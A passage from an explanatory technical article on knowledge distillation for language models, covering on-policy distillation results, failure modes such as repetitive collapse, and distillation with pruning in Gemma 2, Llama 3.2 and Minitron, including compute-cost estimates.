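$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,r(y) \;-\; \alpha\,\bar D(x, y)\Big]$$

where $r(y)$ is a score for the whole response, $\bar D$ is the average token-level divergence from the teacher, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The gradient of the second term again ignores the effect on sampling. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Here the penalty is for moving away from the teacher, so it also pulls the student towards a better model.

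The GKD paper tested this on XSum. The reward was a classifier's estimate of whether the article supports the summary. A larger $\alpha$ gave more overlap with the reference summaries but a smaller gain in factual consistency. The 250-million-parameter student was more consistent than its teacher, which distillation alone would be unlikely to achieve. It also matched the references better than a student trained with the usual penalty.

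### From small students to merged experts

On-policy distillation is now common in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. The Qwen team used it to train small Qwen3 models from large ones. In Qwen3 report results cited by Thinking Machines, a student already trained on teacher-written text scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Starting from that student, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. This reduction in GPU hours depends on already having a strong teacher, because the figures exclude the teacher's own training.

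Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. Fine-tuning on 400,000 teacher-written solutions raised its score on AIME 2024 to 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that fine-tuning alone would have needed 2 million solutions to reach 70%. On-policy distillation used about one-ninth as much compute if those solutions already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if the teacher still had to write them. Both comparisons rely on extrapolation, because nobody ran the larger fine-tuning job.

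Other developers use the method to combine several models of the same size. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026) describes training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and web search, mostly with reinforcement learning. A single student then answers prompts from all these areas, and the relevant specialist grades each token. By default, training combines the specialist's signal with an outcome reward, much as GKD's combined objective does. The student rose from 89.3% to 94.1% on AIME 2025, where the specialist scored 93.9%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, against the specialist's 74.2%. Web browsing transferred less well, rising from 42.5% to 45.4% against the specialist's 51.7%, and creative writing got worse.

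In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared this recipe with the alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On a scale where 0 is the starting student's level and 1 is the specialists' level, the recipe scored 0.94. Reinforcement learning on all areas at once scored 0.88, the best way of averaging the specialists' weights scored 0.86, and fine-tuning on the specialists' text scored 0.82.

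*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used to train the previous model. DeepSeek computes reverse KL over the whole vocabulary because estimates from one sampled token were noisy and often made training unstable. Storing more than 100,000 logits per token for every teacher would take too much space, so the training system saves only each teacher's last hidden state, the much shorter vector from which the model computes its logits, and recomputes the logits when needed.

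Developers have not settled on one divergence for merging experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two experts with full-vocabulary reverse KL, while *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes merging four with forward KL on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with the remaining probability lumped together.

### When a better teacher doesn't help

A teacher's test scores are a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same student, R1-Distill-1.5B, with each of two teachers. With JustRL, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher. With R1-Distill-7B, the student did not improve at all, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL.

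They then made JustRL the student. Distilling from the original R1-Distill-1.5B erased almost all of JustRL's gains from reinforcement learning, and so did distilling from R1-Distill-7B, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL. The student evidently moves towards the teacher's token probabilities whether or not they lead to better answers. The two R1-Distill models had learned from the same data, so their probabilities on the student's text were nearly interchangeable.

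Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must have abilities the student lacks but reason similarly to the student. In successful runs, the overlap between the two models' lists of most likely next tokens rose from 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. The need for similar reasoning may help explain why merging specialist models works well, since Xiaomi's specialists, trained with reinforcement learning, start from the same checkpoint as the student.

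### Unfamiliar prefixes

Student-written text exposes the student's mistakes, but it also requires the teacher to make predictions in contexts it would rarely produce itself. Li and colleagues took student responses longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Some decline is inevitable because less of the answer is left to change, but training also worked less well with long responses. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens per response worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run, and in the 15,000-token run the instability began at the ends of responses and spread towards the start.

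One remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first. Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 teacher-written responses and got better results throughout the on-policy stage, but that student also received more training, which could explain part of the difference. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* that the preparation itself helps. They found that it could make later on-policy training much more effective even when it barely changed the student's accuracy at the time.

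Fu and colleagues instead restrict the student's sampling to its more likely tokens (top-p sampling), which avoids some of the strangest prefixes. Li and colleagues also had success with prompts from the teacher's own training, but they recommend mixing in other prompts because the teacher's prompts sharply reduced the student's entropy.

### Noisy estimates and mismatched tokens

Many implementations compare the models only on the token that the student sampled. This estimate is correct on average, but individual values can mislead. Student B from the earlier example usually gets a negative reward and only rarely the large positive one. Fu and colleagues saw the same imbalance when they distilled OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most tokens had negative rewards, so the few tokens with positive rewards, often filler words, had a large influence on training.

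They propose comparing the models on the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens, after rescaling both sets of probabilities to add up to 1. They tested the parts of their method separately on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem. The top-$K$ comparison alone lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 17.7%. With top-p sampling added, accuracy was 23.6%, against 21.6% for the one-token method with the same sampling.

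One-token comparisons are also sensitive to differences in how the models split text. For example, the student might write the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens where the teacher would use two. The teacher then gives the first token a low probability, so the loss penalises the student for correct text. Leaving such tokens out of the loss raised the one-token method's average on five maths benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.7%. Top-$K$ matching scored 41.7% without this masking and 41.5% with it, so most of its advantage over the plain one-token method may come from being less sensitive to mismatched tokens.

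Li and colleagues found that using a single sampled token worked about as well as using the 4, 16 or 64 most likely ones. But their student and teacher came from the same original model, which probably made the one-token signal less noisy. The case for using more of the distribution is stronger when the models differ more or when there are many teachers, as in DeepSeek-V4.

### Collapse and the limits of the student's own text

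Thinking Machines called reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means the teacher would probably behave the same way. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They distilled Qwen3-4B into the untuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the one-token method. The loss converged normally, but 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's responses hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

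This happens because the loss is computed for each token given the text before it. Once a response starts repeating itself, another repetition is often the most likely continuation, even for a teacher that would rarely have started the loop. Before training, the teacher's token scores were already higher for the student's long, repetitive responses, and training made those responses more common. Excluding responses that hit the length limit from the loss raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from Li and colleagues' fine-tuned student raised it to 16.4%.

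Even successful runs may mostly make the student more reliable at what it can already do. Cui and colleagues trained two copies of R1-Distill-1.5B, each with a different teacher, and sampled at least 256 answers to each problem from three years of AIME. The gains were largest when the student had only one attempt and disappeared as the number of attempts grew. After extra sampling and manual checks, they found that the original student had solved 73 problems at least once. The distilled students solved 65 and 63, all among those 73. The original student had more attempts at some problems, so the lower totals don't prove that distillation removed any abilities.

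In a related test, *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained students only on problems they were failing. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the KL divergence kept decreasing. The same training pipeline raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the student was not failing most of the problems.

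## What does distillation add to pretraining and pruning in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron?

Distillation during pretraining is generally supervised KD on an ordinary corpus, because pretraining covers trillions of tokens, far more than a student could reasonably generate, and an untrained student would generate only gibberish. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models this way. Meta's Llama 3.2 and NVIDIA's Minitron models start instead from a pruned copy of a larger model, and distillation recovers performance lost in pruning.

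### Gemma 2

Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models learned from a larger model's probabilities on 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens, respectively. The 27B model trained on 13 trillion tokens without distillation. The distillation loss is cross-entropy with the teacher's distribution, which has the same gradient as forward KL.

In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's Gemma Team used distillation to improve the results of a long training run, whereas developers often use it to shorten training. The team argues that small models are still under-trained after trillions of tokens, but that adding more text brings ever smaller gains. They trained on more than 50 times the compute-optimal number of tokens under scaling theory, and used the teacher's richer targets to simulate an even longer run.

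Gemma 2's main ablation compares two 2B models, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The model distilled from a 7B teacher averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the one trained from scratch. Distillation from the same teacher also lowered perplexity from 23 to 21 for a 200-million-parameter student, from 19 to 17 at 400 million and from 17 to 15 at 1 billion, so the benefit did not shrink as the student grew.

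The two 2B models saw the same number of tokens, but they did not use the same amount of compute. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the full cost of distillation into three parts:

$$\text{cost} \approx \underbrace{3F_S D_S}_{\text{student training}} + \underbrace{F_T D_S}_{\text{teacher logits}} + \underbrace{3F_T D_T}_{\text{teacher training}}$$

Here $F_S$ and $F_T$ are the numbers of operations per token in one forward pass of the student and teacher, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens on which they train. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter. Training the 2B student therefore takes about 12 billion operations per token, and computing the 7B teacher's logits takes another 14 billion. Even excluding the teacher's own training, the distilled model used about 2.2 times as much compute as the model trained from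 scratch. With the same compute, the latter could have trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

The Gemma Team also point out that the new 2B model averages 48.7, against 44.2 for its Gemma 1 predecessor, despite training on 2 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion. This is weaker evidence for distillation because the architecture also changed.

In post-training, the Gemma 2 team fine-tuned the models on responses written mostly by a larger teacher. They also used on-policy distillation, citing MiniLLM and GKD.

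### Storing the teacher's probabilities

A developer can run the teacher alongside the student, or run it once in advance and save its output. Saved output can be reused to train several students, but it can take up a lot of storage. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, so at two bytes per entry, the full distribution for one token takes about half a megabyte. The distributions for 8 trillion tokens would take about 4 exabytes (4 million terabytes).

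Gemma 3, Google's next generation, was also trained by distillation at every model size, but it uses far less of each teacher distribution. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), training samples 256 vocabulary entries per position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then sets the other probabilities to zero and rescales the sampled ones to sum to 1. If each entry takes two bytes for the probability and four for the token ID, 8 trillion positions would need about 12 petabytes, roughly 1/330 of the storage needed for the full distributions.

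A simpler way to save space is to keep only the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens, as in *Let the Data Decide* (2026). When the target is rescaled, the loss also needs only the student's logits for those tokens, which *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) lists as a possible further saving. But the student never learns about the rest of the distribution, whereas sampling sometimes includes less likely tokens. If the earlier four-token teacher (0.50, 0.45, 0.04, 0.01) kept only its top two tokens, the target would become 0.53, 0.47, 0 and 0, and the student would learn that the last two never occur. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, found that accuracy dropped significantly when they kept 100 tokens or fewer. Larger values of $k$ avoided the drop but did no better than the full distribution.

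### Llama 3.2

Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama 3.1 8B in a single step. It then pretrained them on up to 9 trillion tokens, using logits from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as token-level targets (*Llama 3.2*, 2024).

Generating the logits took a small part of the computation. Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists 370,000 GPU hours for training the 1B model, 460,000 for the 3B model and 86,000 for generating logits. That seems too few hours for the 70B teacher to have processed all 9 trillion training tokens. An H100 GPU performs at most about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second, so the 70B model could process at most 2.2 trillion tokens in 86,000 hours. 8-bit arithmetic would double that limit, but only to about half of the training tokens. Meta probably used the 70B teacher's logits for only part of the training.

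Llama 3.2 provides little evidence of how much distillation helps. Meta did not publish the loss function, how it combined the two teachers, the details of the pruning, or a comparison with models trained without pruning or distillation. The benchmark scores in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.2 1B*, a copy of the model card, show only the combined result. On MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%, the 3B base model scored 58.0, the 1B model 32.2 and the original 8B model 66.7.

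### How Minitron prunes a model

Muralidharan and colleagues published much more detail about Minitron, including separate tests of pruning and distillation. They started from Nemotron-4 15B, which NVIDIA had trained on 8 trillion tokens, and produced an 8B and a 4B model in four steps:

1. Run 1,024 text samples through the model and record its activations. This needs only forward passes, so it avoids the large memory cost of computing gradients.
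2. Score each neuron, attention head and embedding channel by the size of its activations.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring ones by cutting the corresponding rows and columns out of the weight matrices.
4. Retrain the smaller model to match the original model's next-token probabilities, using forward KL alone.

The score for unit $i$ averages its activation over the positions in each sample and then combines the samples:

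$$F_i = \sqrt{\sum_b \Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s |a_{b,s,i}|\Big)^2}$$

where $a_{b,s,i}$ is the activation at position $s$ of sample $b$, and $S$ is the number of positions. For an attention head, the length of its output vector replaces $|a|$. The choice of average matters. Immediately after pruning to 8B, this formula gave a validation loss of 7.18, while the worst of the nine variants gave 10.55.

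Even 7.18 is a very poor loss for a language model, and the best model before retraining is often not the best one afterwards. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore briefly retrained 15 candidate architectures for the 8B model and 18 for the 4B model, on 1.8 billion tokens each. The ranking of the 8B candidates settled after about 300 steps.

The Minitron paper found a similar reversal between width pruning, which makes each layer narrower, and depth pruning, which removes whole layers. A mixture of the two was ahead of width pruning alone at first, but fell behind after about 200 steps. After 1.8 billion tokens, the width-pruned model had a loss of 2.05 with 7.7 billion parameters, while the depth-pruned model had a loss of 2.16 even though it kept 9.4 billion.

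### Is it the pruning or the distillation?

Muralidharan and colleagues trained 4B models in several ways to separate the two effects. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Starting weights | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Next-token | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random | Next-token | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
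| Pruned from 15B | Next-token | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from 15B | Distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from 15B to 8B, then to 4B | Distillation | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

Nearly all of the gain on HellaSwag came from pruning. All of the gain on MMLU came from distillation, without which the pruned model did no better than guessing. Pruning in two steps helped further, although the 100 billion tokens apparently don't include those used to retrain the intermediate 8B model.

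Muralidharan and colleagues treat 100 billion tokens of distillation and 150 billion tokens of ordinary training as equal in compute, but their own figures for compute per training step suggest a larger ratio. The 15B teacher's forward pass takes slightly more compute than a training step for the 4B student, so an equal budget would have allowed about 220 billion tokens of ordinary training. The comparison therefore favours distillation, but this probably doesn't explain the 13-point gap on MMLU, since even training from scratch on 400 billion tokens only reached 26.2.

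The paper's appendix also compares the two directions of KL divergence. For a depth-pruned 8B model, validation loss was 2.16 with forward KL and 2.67 with reverse KL. The gap was much smaller on an older Nemotron model with the ordinary next-token loss added, where forward KL gave 2.117 and reverse KL gave 2.140. Forward KL alone gave 2.107. These tests favour forward KL to some extent, because validation loss also penalises a model for giving low probability to real text. They are still relevant to pretraining, where the aim is to cover all kinds of text, whereas MiniLLM's argument for reverse KL concerns a student that has to write one good response.

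### How much does Minitron save?

Minitron 8B scored 63.8 on MMLU after retraining on 94 billion tokens. Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier NVIDIA model trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7. The claim that Minitron needs up to 40 times fewer training tokens is based on this comparison, which includes only the student's tokens. It excludes the 8 trillion used to train the 15B teacher, although the student inherits much of what the teacher learned, first through the pruned weights and then through the distillation targets.

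The saving for the whole family is therefore much smaller. A training step costs $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations for the 15B model, $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ for the 8B and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for the 4B. If all three would otherwise train for the same number of steps, and pruning cuts the steps for the two smaller ones by a factor of 40, the saving is

$$\frac{4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2}{4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40} = \frac{8.1}{4.49} \approx 1.80$$

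This leaves out the teacher's forward passes during distillation. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a training step, or 1.47 in the same units, so distilling two students with one-fortieth of the steps adds only 0.07. The saving falls from 1.80-fold to 1.77-fold, because training the 15B model dominates both totals. The forward passes matter more for a developer who already has the large model. The two smaller models would then take 0.17 units of compute instead of 3.7, a 22-fold saving, compared with 40-fold if the forward passes are left out. Briefly training the candidate architectures would reduce the saving a little further.

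### Pruning other companies' models

The original recipe assumes access to the teacher's training data, which most companies keep private. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, applied it to Mistral NeMo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B using NVIDIA's own data. The original models were poor teachers on this text, so the team first fine-tuned them on about 100 billion tokens of it, which they call teacher correction. This lowered the student's validation loss by more than 6%. Teacher correction worked equally well when run in parallel with distillation, so a developer can start pruning before it finishes.

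The 8B model pruned from Mistral NeMo scored 69.5 on MMLU, compared with 69.0 for the original 12B model and 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Sreenivas and colleagues again report using 40 times fewer training tokens, this time 380 billion against Llama's 15 trillion. That comparison leaves out the tokens used in Mistral NeMo's original training and in the teacher correction.

They also pruned Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size in two ways. The width-pruned version keeps all 32 layers but makes them narrower, and the depth-pruned version keeps 16 layers at full width.

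| Model | Relative speed | MMLU | GSM8K | GSM8K after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 65.3 | 48.6 | 83.8 |
| 4B, width-pruned | 1.8 | 60.5 | 41.2 | 79.8 |
| 4B, depth-pruned | 2.7 | 58.7 | 16.8 | 71.1 |

Depth pruning gives the faster model, because layers run one after another, but it lowers the grade-school maths score by about two-thirds. Instruction tuning narrows the gap between the two 4B models from 24 points to 9. Speeds are in requests per second on one GPU, with batches of 64 for the 4B models and 32 for the 8B model, so part of the speed gain comes from more free memory for larger batches.

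Validation loss is also an imperfect guide to which layers to remove. Removing 16 scattered layers gave a lower loss than removing 16 consecutive ones (layers 16 to 31), but the model with scattered layers removed scored 50% on Winogrande, a two-choice test of common sense, which is no better than guessing. The model with consecutive layers removed scored 59.5%. The difference persisted during retraining.

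### When does ordinary training catch up?

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss. They found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. The teacher must also already exist or have other uses, such as serving customers or teaching several students. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, using the whole budget for ordinary training gives a better model.

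Above the threshold, ordinary training catches up because a model trained on real text keeps learning about language, while a distilled student can only approach what its teacher learned. Gemma 2's ablation stopped at 500 billion tokens, a quarter of what the final 2B model used, so distillation's 7.4-point lead may have shrunk by the end of the full training run. However, the formula predicts loss, and benchmark scores may behave differently. It also describes students that start from random weights, so it doesn't directly apply to Minitron.

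A stronger teacher is not always better in pretraining either. In the scaling experiments, a teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, and lowering that loss eventually made the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, because a very good teacher is harder for the student to imitate. The Gemma Team suspect that small teachers often look better in experiments because a weaker teacher acts as regularisation, which in many studies outweighs the benefit of more accurate targets.

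### Reasoning against factual recall

Many developers now add a mid-training stage, in which a pretrained model continues next-token training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained 1B students with instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models as teachers. A moderate amount of forward KL improved both reasoning and factual recall when the student started from random weights. In the mid-training setting, where the student started from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens, the same data and loss improved reasoning but reduced recall.

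The table gives averages with a 7B teacher, over six reasoning tests and three tests of open-ended factual questions. The post-training did not use distillation.

| Mid-training loss | Reasoning | Recall | Reasoning after post-training | Recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Half next-token, half forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Half next-token, half reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
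| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

He and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to facts on which the teacher's predictions are uncertain. They sorted factual questions into five groups by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer. By the end of pretraining, the student answered 67% of the questions correctly in the lowest-entropy group and only 5% in the highest. The facts left to learn in mid-training were therefore mostly those where the teacher's distribution is spread out and gives the right answer little probability.

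This slows learning because the gradient of forward KL pushes the correct token's logit up by only $p - q$, compared with $1 - q$ in ordinary training, where $p$ and $q$ are again the teacher's and the student's probabilities. With equal weights, the total push is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)$. When both models give the correct token little probability, this is about half the usual push, which matches what He and colleagues measured for the highest-entropy facts.

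Their remedy, Switch Distillation, applies reverse KL to the 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy is lowest and the ordinary next-token loss to the rest. It recovered only a little of the lost recall during mid-training, but after post-training it beat ordinary training on both measures. All the runs used the same number of tokens, so the comparison, like Gemma 2's, leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher.

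Retraining a pruned model resembles mid-training, because the student has already learned a great deal. A loss of recall might not lower Minitron's MMLU scores, because MMLU is multiple-choice. In He and colleagues' experiment, forward KL raised the MMLU score from 43.6 to 49.5 while open-ended recall fell. But Minitron's teachers were base models without instruction tuning, and pruning had damaged the students' existing knowledge, so distillation may have restored more facts than it suppressed.
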